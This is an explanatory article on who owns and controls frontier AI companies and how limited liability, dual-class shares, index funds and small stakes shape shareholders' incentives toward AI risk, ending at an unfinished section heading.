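# Ownership structure and investor incentives in frontier AI companies

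## What shareholders own and who controls the companies

A frontier AI company trains AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in most of the American ones. Alphabet (the parent of Google, which makes the Gemini models), Meta and Microsoft have been listed on stock exchanges for many years. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has filed to go public. Shareholders gain if the technology makes money, but if it does serious damage, much of the damage falls on people who own no shares. How this mismatch affects the companies' behaviour depends partly on who owns them and how much say the owners have.

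A share carries two rights, and a company can separate them. The cash-flow right is a claim on the company's profits and on its value if someone buys it. Microsoft has paid dividends since 2003, and Alphabet and Meta since 2024, but shareholders in younger companies depend mostly on the resale price of their shares. The voting right lets shareholders elect directors and decide matters put to them, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that sets out the classes of share. In the simplest arrangement, which most frontier AI companies do not use, every share has one vote, so a holder with 3% of the profits has 3% of the votes.

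At Anthropic, shareholders can own much of the company without controlling it. Ten shares bought for $830 at the initial public offering price of $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) carry the same claim on profits per share as Google's, but they make up less than one billionth of the company. Google's 1.77 billion shares make up 13.4%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Neither Google's shares nor the shares that give Amazon 14.6% carry any votes. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold one special share that has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that all the ordinary shares divide the other 49.9%, however many there are. The co-founders also own about 240 million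 ordinary shares each, which together is slightly fewer than Google has.

Shareholders also have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. Someone who buys ten Anthropic shares for $830 can lose at most $830. If a court ordered the company to pay more in damages than it owned, the company would go bankrupt, and the injured people would collect part of the award but could not pursue the buyer's savings for the rest. The company itself is liable up to the full value of what it owns, and executives can be liable for their own wrongdoing. Courts occasionally make owners pay, mainly when the owners of a small company treated its money as their own. The law professor Robert Thompson reviewed about 1,600 American cases for *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) and found none in which a court made shareholders of a public company pay.

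### Directors and their duties

Shareholders usually elect a board of directors but do not run the company themselves. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest commitments, issues new shares and oversees the risks that executives take. Its legal power over the chief executive is not always enough in practice. OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, fired Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

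Directors owe a duty of care, to inform themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company and not for themselves. In Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, directors of an ordinary corporation owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Delaware's courts have generally taken this to mean that directors must serve the shareholders' long-run financial interest. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, defended a measure aimed at a minority shareholder by arguing that it protected the site's culture of community service. The court rejected the defence, holding that directors of a for-profit corporation could not adopt a policy of forgoing shareholder value for the sake of others.

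Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake. A board that held back an AI model because it might be dangerous could defend the delay as a way to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation, and would very probably win. Directors of an ordinary corporation therefore have a good deal of room to be careful, but the law does not oblige them to use it for the benefit of outsiders, beyond what regulation requires.

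A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial company is also a PBC. SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary corporations.

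### Private and listed companies

A private company largely chooses its own shareholders. It sells stock to founders, employees, investment funds and wealthy individuals, restricts resale, and publishes little about itself. A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where anyone may buy them. US law requires a company raising money from the public to first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), on Form S-1, and give it to buyers. The company may begin by submitting a confidential draft for the SEC's staff to review. Once listed, it must publish audited accounts every year, interim accounts in between, and notice of major events. Before each shareholder meeting, it must also publish a proxy statement that sets out what shareholders will vote on.

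SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026 and listed in June, raising $75 billion. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

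OpenAI confirmed its own confidential IPO filing on 8 June (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*), but it has not listed. By 1 December it had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. In the meantime it was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investor interest fell short.

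Listing on Nasdaq changed who can own SpaceX and Anthropic much more than it changed who controls them. Nasdaq normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors. Both companies describe themselves as controlled companies, and SpaceX said in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intended to use the exemptions.

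### Owners and managers

The idea that a company's owners may not control it goes back to *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means. They studied who could in practice choose the board at the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In 44% of them, holding 58% of the 200 companies' combined wealth, they concluded that nobody owned enough stock to do so and that the managers effectively chose their own successors. The largest shareholders of the telephone company AT&T and of US Steel each owned less than 1% of the stock. Ownership is called diffuse when it is spread among so many holders that none has a large enough stake to steer the company. Some of the classifications rested on guesswork, and later researchers found large shareholders to be more common than the book suggests, especially outside the United States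 and Britain. The frontier AI companies mostly fit another of the book's categories, "control by a legal device", which covered 21% of the companies studied. In these, the public owns much of the company, but a known group keeps control through a device such as non-voting stock or a small class of shares with outsized voting power.

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the effects of the split between ownership and control in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). If a manager owns a fraction α of the company's shares, each dollar of company money she spends on something only she enjoys costs her α dollars, and the other shareholders bear the rest. With a 5% stake, she will spend a dollar on anything worth more than five cents to her, whereas a sole owner would spend it only on something worth a dollar to her. Outside investors can foresee this and pay less for their shares,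 which gives her a reason to accept audits and other limits before she sells. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of what owners spend on monitoring, what managers spend on guarantees of good behaviour, and the loss that remains after both. They applied similar reasoning to lenders, since shareholders of an indebted company can gain from a gamble if the lenders bear most of the loss.

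Jensen and Meckling judge managers by what shareholders want, which matters when the danger is to people outside the company. A chief executive who gave up revenue to make a model safer, against the wishes of profit-seeking shareholders, would be imposing an agency cost. Aligning managers with shareholders makes a company more careful only if the shareholders care more about the danger than the managers do, so in this case it would make the company less careful.

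### Who holds control in December 2026

The table takes the companies in turn. An economic holder is anyone with cash-flow rights, whether or not votes come with them.

| Company | Can the public buy shares? | Largest economic holders | Who elects most of the board | What an ordinary buyer's vote can decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%), neither with votes; the seven co-founders | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees | Nothing while most co-founders agree; if they cannot, their special share follows the split among ordinary shares |
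| OpenAI | Not yet | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025); the OpenAI Foundation (26%) | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, which appoints every director | Nothing; there are no public buyers yet |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk | Musk, through shares with ten votes each | Nothing against Musk's wishes |
| Alphabet | Yes, with or without a vote | Index-fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Page and Brin together, through ten-vote shares | Nothing if Page and Brin agree |
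| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg; Vanguard and BlackRock | Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares | Nothing against Zuckerberg's wishes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Vanguard and BlackRock | All shareholders, one vote per share | Board elections and shareholder proposals, jointly with other holders |
| Leading Chinese developers | Alibaba, in New York and Hong Kong; Zhipu and MiniMax, in Hong Kong since January 2026; not DeepSeek | Investment institutions at Alibaba; founder Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek | Alibaba's shareholders, from a list on which its managers' partnership nominates the majority; Liang at DeepSeek | At Alibaba, whether to accept the nominees |

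Microsoft is the only American company of the six where ordinary shareholders could replace the board if enough of them agreed. Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. Delaware law still gives a class of shares its own vote on charter changes that would damage that class's particular rights. That vote protects the holders' property but gives them no say over how the company develops AI.

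At Anthropic and OpenAI, bodies that are supposed to serve a mission have the power to choose directors. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's trust appoints four of the seven directors and the co-founders' votes decide the other three. However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake dates from the company's restructuring in October 2025, and share sales since then may have reduced it, but the foundation's power over the board does not depend on the size of its stake.

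Although the public can't buy OpenAI shares directly, anyone who owns Microsoft stock has an indirect interest in OpenAI, and anyone who owns Alphabet or Amazon stock has one in Anthropic. These indirect owners have even less say than direct ones. A foreign buyer of Alibaba stock, by contrast, gets a share in a Cayman Islands holding company, which relies on contracts for its claim on some of the Chinese businesses. If shareholders vote down one of the Alibaba Partnership's board nominees, the partnership can install someone else until the next annual meeting.

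Whether shareholders push these companies towards caution or away from it depends on what they want, what they can know and what they can do. Amazon and Google probably know Anthropic's business better than any other outside shareholder, since they supply its computing power and sell its models, but they have no votes. A Microsoft shareholder has a vote but knows little beyond what the company publishes. Musk has both the information and the votes at SpaceX, so shareholder influence there depends almost entirely on what he wants.

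## How small stakes affect what shareholders want

Most people who own part of a frontier AI company own very little of it, and a familiar argument concludes that they will want it to take too much risk. The argument has four premises:

1. Shareholders collect the company's gains in proportion to their shares.
2. Limited liability caps their losses at what they invested.
3. If the company causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares, and the company cannot afford to compensate them.
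4. Shareholders want whatever raises the expected value of their own holdings, meaning the average outcome weighted by probability.

It follows that shareholders will back some risks that society as a whole would refuse.

An imaginary company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release has a 99% chance of adding $50 billion to the company's value and a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, in which case paying the victims' claims would take everything the company has.

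- Shareholders expect 0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion = **+$39.5 billion**.
- Society, shareholders included, expects 0.99 × $50 billion − 0.01 × $20 trillion = **−$150.5 billion**.

The $190 billion difference between the two results is the expected harm that the company could not pay for. A shareholder with $10,000 of stock expects to gain $395 from the release. If she had to bear her full share of the harm, a disaster would cost her $190,000 on top of her investment, and she would expect to lose $1,505 from the release.

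With these numbers, shareholders gain as long as the chance of disaster is below about 4.8%, while society should refuse anything above about 0.25%, so their interests conflict only between those two figures. The cap also makes no difference to smaller accidents. A company worth $1 trillion that expects to pay in full for a $10 billion accident has every reason to take the whole cost into account.

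Limited liability protects a founder as much as a small saver, so it doesn't by itself explain why small stakes would make things worse. The difference comes from how much of a person's wealth is in the company. A disaster would nearly ruin a founder with 90% of her wealth in the stock, so she might reject a release even though the odds favour her. A saver with 1% of her wealth in it can consider only the average payoff. Jensen and Meckling's lenders can at least charge more interest when shareholders might gamble at their expense, but the public has no contract that lets it charge for the risk.

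### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety, because the utility can lose at most $100 million.

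In Shavell's model, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and L is the harm. Society does best when x + p(x)·L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets, y, are worth less than L minimises x + p(x)·y instead. In the AI example, y is $1 trillion and L is $20 trillion, so shareholders count only one-twentieth of the harm. A safety measure that halved the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% would be worth about $100 billion to society but only about $5 billion to them.

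A company's incentive to be careful also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than it should have. Shavell showed that a company that can't pay in full has a stronger reason to be careful under negligence, because proper care removes its liability altogether. Suppose the safety measure above costs $8 billion and a court would regard it as proper care. Under negligence, the company spends $8 billion and avoids an expected bill of $10 billion. Under strict liability, the same $8 billion reduces the expected bill only from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the company is better off skipping the measure.

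A prominent proposal, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), argues for strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause harm too large for any victim or insurer to absorb. Under strict liability, even a careful company would have to pay for harm it causes despite its precautions, so it might decide not to build the system at all. Courts also wouldn't have to decide what proper care is for a technology this new. But strict liability deters a company less when the harm is too large for the company to pay for. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages, which would enlarge the pool of money and give each company a reason to watch the others. Even so, six companies worth $1 trillion each would cover less than a third of $20 trillion in damages.

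Compulsory insurance is the other obvious remedy. Few companies in this position would buy full cover voluntarily. For Shavell's injurer with $30,000, 70% of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses he would never have had to pay himself. Forcing him to buy the policy makes him face the full expected cost of his activity, and if the insurer can see how careful he is and set the premium accordingly, he takes the right amount of care. If the insurer can't see this, he may take less care than he would with his own money at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that a minimum-assets rule may then work better, although it shuts out some poorer firms whose activities are worthwhile.

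However, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which an injurer who can't pay in full spends more on safety than society would want. This can happen when spending on precautions reduces what victims could collect after an accident, so part of the spending costs the injurer nothing. At a 1% chance of disaster, this effect is tiny compared with the effect of ignoring 95% of the harm.

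Owners seem to respond to the cap on their liability in practice. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in pollution control; the evidence did not point to higher production. The finding is good evidence about owners who, like a parent company, control the business and can cut its safety budget themselves, but much weaker evidence about people who own ten shares each.

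### Proposals to make shareholders pay

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman proposed removing the cap on shareholders' liability. Shareholders would pay whatever damages the company couldn't, each in proportion to her stake. They contrasted this with the rule for partnerships, where a victim can pursue any one partner for the whole sum. If a hotel fire left $200 million in damages unpaid, an investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million under their proposal but could owe all of it under the partnership rule. Under the proposal, investors would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, so managers who cared about the share price would have a reason to reduce the danger.

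Hansmann and Kraakman pointed out that limited liability partly explains why damages claims have bankrupted very few listed companies. The low number therefore doesn't show that the problem is rare. A company with $3 billion that causes $10 billion of harm can settle for $2.5 billion and stay in business, because the victims know they could never collect more than $3 billion. Hansmann and Kraakman also cited asbestos claims, which had bankrupted eleven major companies by 1991. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion into a trust for victims, which ran out after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims.

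*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985) makes the best-known case for capping shareholders' losses at the amount they invested. It argues that without the cap, every share would put the holder's entire wealth at risk, so investors would own fewer companies and spend more effort watching each. Proportional liability would address much of this concern, because each shareholder would owe only their share of the company's debts, even if other shareholders couldn't pay. California had a version of it until 1931, and people there still bought shares.

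Hansmann and Kraakman also argued that shareholders could afford the bills, because even a catastrophic judgment would be unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. Someone with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would then lose $25,000 at worst. In the AI example, however, the unpaid harm is nineteen times the company's value. The same investor would lose her $5,000 stake and owe another $95,000, which together equal her whole portfolio. Many shareholders could not pay, and personal bankruptcy would again cap their liability.

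The strongest objections concerned enforcement. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that dangerous companies' shares would end up with people courts couldn't reach, such as foreigners whose governments wouldn't enforce the judgment, or holders too small to be worth pursuing. Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, replied that Congress could send all the claims to a single court and charge the cost of collection to shareholders who refused to pay. It could also require companies in risky industries to have, say, 60% of their shares held by people courts could reach, unless they bought a great deal of insurance. Hansmann and Kraakman admitted that the 60% figure was arbitrary and that foreign shareholders were the hardest problem.

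In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) lists AI among the technologies that could cause ever-larger disasters and proposes making only the people who control a company liable. Holding them liable would usually take one lawsuit, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the United States. Ordinary shareholders would keep their protection, so their preferences would stay the same. Someone like Musk or Zuckerberg would have much more to lose than their shares, although even a trillion-dollar fortune would cover only about a twentieth of the unpaid $19 trillion. The rule would be harder to apply to Anthropic, because its trustees have no financial stake and its founders have only part of the power.

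None of these rules does anything about human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

### Harm that would also kill the shareholders

Shareholders also live in the society that the company endangers, so they can be among the victims, a possibility left out of the capped-loss argument. If the unpaid $19 trillion in the example fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each would lose about $56,000. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $560, so an American would need more than about $14,000 of the stock for the expected gain to exceed it. If the harm were spread over 8 billion people worldwide, the threshold would be about $600.

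The position changes more if the disaster could kill everyone. Suppose a company can choose a riskier course that raises its value by a fraction g and adds Δp to the chance that a shareholder dies. She has w dollars in the company and would pay for safety at a rate of V dollars per death avoided. She gains w·g and loses Δp·V, so she breaks even when

w = Δp·V / g.

Governments use a figure for V, called the value of a statistical life, to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's official value for 2023 was $13.2 million. With V at $13 million, a gain of 20% and an added risk of 0.1%, the break-even holding is $65,000. Someone with less than that in the company should want it to be careful. The buyer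 of ten Anthropic shares in the previous section would gain $166 from the riskier course but would pay $13,000 to avoid the added risk.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as these break-even holdings show:

| Added risk of death | Company gains 5% | Company gains 20% | Company doubles in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | $26,000 | $6,500 | $1,300 |
| 0.1% | $260,000 | $65,000 | $13,000 |
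| 1% | $2.6 million | $650,000 | $130,000 |

A shareholder can avoid a financial loss by selling her shares in time, but selling doesn't reduce the added risk to her life.

The break-even holding depends on several assumptions. The added risk includes only what this company's choice adds, given what its competitors will do. If a rival would soon build much the same system anyway, holding back might avoid only a tenth of the danger, and the break-even holding would fall from $65,000 to $6,500. The formula also counts only the shareholder's own life. A mother who valued the lives of her two children as highly as her own would need $195,000 in the company before she favoured the riskier course. The result also depends on how large the shareholder believes the added risk is. Someone who thinks it is zero will favour the riskier course even with a single share.

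The formula's biggest omission is how AI might affect her apart from raising the share price. If she expects cheaper goods and better medicine worth $13,000 to her, she should accept the 0.1% risk even if she owns no shares. If she expects to lose her job, she should want more caution than the formula implies. The formula therefore shows that small shareholders' shares give them very little reason to favour risk, but not whether they favour caution overall.

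V also varies from person to person, because richer people pay more to avoid a given risk. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman estimated in 2017 that V rises about 0.5% to 0.7% for each 1% rise in income within the United States, and roughly in proportion to income when comparing countries. If V rose in exact proportion to wealth, only the share of a person's wealth in the company would matter, not the size of the holding. For someone worth $500,000 with V at $13 million, the break-even point is 13% of her wealth. At the same ratio of V to wealth, a billionaire with 2% of her fortune in the company should prefer caution, while an employee with half her modest savings in it should prefer the gamble. A founder with 90% of her wealth in the company would favour the riskier course unless V was more than 180 times her wealth. Whether V is the same for everybody or proportional to wealth, founders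 and early employees are the most likely to favour the risk, and ordinary savers who hold small stakes in many companies are the least likely.

The economist Charles Jones studied the same trade-off for society in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society chooses how long to keep using it. Society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. The shareholder's break-even condition can be written in the same form, as V/w = g/Δp.

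Jones's answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would be about 55 times higher, and the chance of extinction along the way would be about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%. In this second case, richer people gain less from more consumption but still lose as much by dying. Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also cured diseases and lengthened lives, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

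Everyone in Jones's model shares in the growth. A small shareholder is fully exposed to the danger but receives almost none of a company's profits, so she has less reason to accept the risk than the average person in the model, unless the benefits reach her in some other way.

### Why the company may never hear from them

Even if most shareholders would prefer caution, they have little reason to do anything about it. Suppose $100,000 of research into the management of a $1 trillion company would uncover a problem, and fixing it would add $1 billion to the company's value. Shareholders as a group would gain $10,000 for every dollar spent. But someone who owns $10,000 of the stock would gain only $10, and would need to own $100 million of it to break even. She does better to leave the research to someone else, and so does every other small shareholder. This is called rational apathy, a small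 shareholder's sound decision not to study the company or vote because the effort outweighs any possible return. The economist Anthony Downs made a similar argument about voters in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957).

The same reasoning applies to a danger to her life. Avoiding the 0.1% risk is worth $13,000 to her, which would justify a good deal of effort if it were likely to work. But if the chance that her reading and voting changes the company's decision is one in a million, that effort is worth about a cent to her. Ten million such shareholders would together pay $130 billion to avoid the risk, but none of them has a reason to spend an hour reading and voting.

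The shareholders with enough money in the company to justify speaking up hold tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of its stock, far above the $65,000 break-even point. If many of them are founders or early investors with most of their wealth in the company, they are also above the break-even point that allows for V rising with wealth. Managers will therefore hear mostly from the shareholders with the most to gain from risk, and are likely to assume that the others want a higher share price, as Delaware law encourages directors of an ordinary corporation to do. Many small shareholders own their shares through funds, and the fund managers who vote on their behalf have their own incentives.

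Easterbrook and Fischel would count much of this apathy as a benefit, since limited liability lets people own hundreds of companies without watching any of them. This view is reasonable when the worst outcome is that investors lose their money.

### Whether owning shares changes people's attitudes

The arguments so far take people's preferences as given and cover what a shareholding adds to them. Owning shares might also change what people pay attention to, and therefore what they want.

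The best evidence comes from an experiment in Israel, reported in *Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2019). The researchers recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the election of March 2015. They randomly chose 1,036 to receive assets and gave the other 309 nothing. Most of the assets were worth $50 or $100 and tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares and indices, though some people received vouchers to invest in an index instead. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision, which gave them a reason to follow the market. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the trading. When they asked participants what the trading study was for, only one mentioned the elections.

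Among those offered assets, 30.9% voted for left-wing parties, which favoured restarting peace talks with the Palestinians, compared with 24.8% of the others. The shares voting for right-wing parties were 31.2% and 35.8% respectively. Controlling for 2013 votes and other differences barely changed the gaps, although the evidence for the fall on the right (p = 0.066) was weaker than for the rise on the left (p = 0.011). The researchers had recruited extra centrist voters, who switch more easily. Reweighting the sample to match the country's Jewish voters reduced the left's gain to 4.3 percentage points and increased the right's loss to 5.1.

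Jha and Shayo think trading made participants more aware of the economic cost of the conflict. Participants became more likely to believe that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but not that it would improve their own finances. To test whether people voted for peace to raise the value of their assets, the researchers cashed out a third of the participants just before the election. The effect was at least as strong in this group. Assets worth $50 had almost as large an effect as assets worth $100. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

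This means that a stake too small to matter financially can still change someone's politics. But the participants had to make a decision every week, while somebody who owns a little Microsoft stock through a pension fund may not know it, let alone follow the company's news.

It is also unclear which way AI shares would push people. Jha and Shayo gave out broad indices and shares in banks and telecom companies, which generally do better in peacetime. They expected large stakes in companies that gain from conflict to do less to increase support for peace. A frontier AI company may be more like those companies if its share price rises when it moves fast and falls when governments regulate it. Someone who holds AI shares through an index fund is closer to the Israeli participants, because a disaster would hurt the fund's other companies. Participants also became more inclined to think that people,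 not the government, should be responsible for helping the poor, which is another reason to doubt that AI shareholders would support regulation. However, participants' overall views on economic policy hardly changed.

According to Axios' *Trump* (2026), President Trump and some industry leaders nevertheless think AI's image would improve if all Americans had a stake in it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promoted the idea to the administration. If people liked AI more, they could be less interested in restraining it.

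Surveys provide little evidence about whether this would work. In April, the nonprofit Just Capital (2026) found that 76% of investors and 70% of the American public expected AI to be good for society within five years, compared with 90% of corporate leaders. The gap between investors and the public is small, and most of the investors in Just Capital's surveys are not the people this question is about. For example, the Just Capital (2025) survey covered 98 institutional investors and analysts, who manage money for a living. In October 2025, Just Capital (2025) reported that investors and the public disagreed on several AI issues but both wanted companies to spend more on safety.

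Individual investors seem unwilling to pay much for good causes. In the Hoover Institution's *2025 Survey of Investors, Retirement Savings, and ESG* (2025), investors of all ages showed little concern about environmental and social issues, and young investors were barely more willing than older ones to give up money to address them. This supports the premise that shareholders put their own returns first when the harm falls on others, but it doesn't show what they would do about a risk to their own lives.

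If two polls are accurate, at least two-thirds of American stock owners would let the government block the release of AI systems it considered too risky. The polling firm Verasight found that 81% of Americans support this power, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (2026). Gallup found in 2025 that about 62% of American adults owned stock, directly or through funds. Even if all of the 19% who didn't support the power owned stock, they would make up less than a third of stock owners.

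That is a large majority, and many of these people own a little of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft through their funds. But it doesn't show that owning the shares affected their views, which would take an experiment like Jha and Shayo's. The registered study *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* comes close, but it asks all participants what they think about regulating AI before it tells some of them that AI may increase the returns to owning shares, software and data centres.

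## Index funds and other diversified owners

Most people who own shares in an AI company through a fund never decided to buy that company. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq-100, in proportions set by the list's publisher. When the publisher adds a company, the fund's manager buys its shares, whatever she thinks of its price or safety, because clients pay her to track the index and leaving the company out would make the fund's return drift from it. Index funds are called passive because they pick shares by formula, but their managers can still vote those shares and talk to the company's board.

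How soon savers own a new AI company therefore depends on the index publishers, who disagreed in 2026 about how quickly to add very large new companies to their indexes.

### How SpaceX and Anthropic entered the indices

Nasdaq runs a stock exchange and also publishes the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on that exchange. More than 200 investment products holding around $800 billion track it, according to Quartz (2026). A newly listed company used to wait at least three months to join. On 30 March 2026, Nasdaq (2026) announced new rules, effective from 1 May, that let the largest ones in much sooner. Nasdaq's methodology for the index sets out this "fast entry" procedure:

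- At the end of the company's seventh trading day, Nasdaq ranks it by its full value, counting unlisted shares as well as listed ones. It qualifies if it would be among the 40 largest companies in the index.
- Nasdaq announces the addition after the tenth trading day.
- The company normally joins after the fifteenth, and no other company has to leave.
- Its weight in the index depends on its listed shares only, and Nasdaq counts no more than three times its free float, meaning the shares that the public can actually trade.

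Under the old rules, a company needed a free float of at least 10%, but Nasdaq counted all its listed shares. The new rules have no minimum. Nasdaq first proposed counting five times the free float, then settled on three times after a consultation. According to Nasdaq's summary of the responses, fund managers mostly supported fast entry. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that it could steer savings into unproven or overvalued companies. Nasdaq also had a commercial interest in the change, since a quick route into the index attracts listings. SpaceX reportedly made early entry a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange (Parekh 2026, in *AI*).

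SpaceX began trading on 12 June and joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July. It had released only about 4% of its shares to the public, so Nasdaq counted about 12% of the company when setting its weight. Quartz reported that this gave SpaceX an effective size of around $300 billion in the index, though its market value was over $2 trillion, and that the bank JPMorgan put its weight at roughly 1.3%. Someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund therefore came to own about $130 of SpaceX without doing anything. JPMorgan expected funds to buy $4.3 billion of the stock. MEXC reported that BNP Paribas, another bank, estimated about $8 billion, and roughly $30 billion once other indices had added SpaceX.

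Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December under the index's rules. A company joins with the annual reshuffle if it has reached its seventh trading day by the day Nasdaq ranks companies for the index. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its seventh trading day was 30 November, the day of the ranking. If it had listed one day later, it would have had to wait at least five more trading days. Parekh reports that JPMorgan expects index funds to buy more than $12 billion of Anthropic's shares, while *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of roughly $4.6 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the company's value on 3 December, which MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) puts at $1.58 trillion.

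On 4 June, eight days before SpaceX listed, S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the S&P 500, rejected three exceptions to its entry rules for very large companies. It said that size alone did not justify an exception. The changes, on which S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) had consulted in April, would have cut the waiting period from twelve months to six, waived the 10% minimum for freely traded shares, and waived the profit test, which requires a company to have made money in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. SpaceX, which lost $4.94 billion in 2025, therefore cannot join the S&P 500 before June 2027, and Anthropic cannot join before November 2027.

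However, the same announcement relaxed the float test for the publisher's total-market indices. A company with a small float can now enter them if its tradable shares are worth at least a tenth of the total market value of the index's 100th-largest company. MSCI and FTSE Russell, whose indices many large institutions follow, also admitted SpaceX within weeks, according to Asianet Newsable. Savers may therefore own both companies through a total-market fund, even though S&P 500 funds hold neither directly.

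Index buying doesn't guarantee a higher share price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq-100, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). At Anthropic, restrictions on selling as many as 303 million shares expire on 15 December, six days before the index funds buy. Employees and early investors could then sell far more shares than the funds need, since $12 billion would buy only about 100 million shares at the 3 December price of about $121.

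These sales would move shares from people who have much of their wealth in Anthropic to people who have very little in it. If the argument about break-even holdings in the previous section is right, the new owners have less reason to favour risk. Index funds will probably buy more as insiders sell, because a company's index weight rises with its free float until about a third of its listed shares trade freely. But because of the special share and the trust, the sales would not change who controls Anthropic.

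### The universal-owner argument

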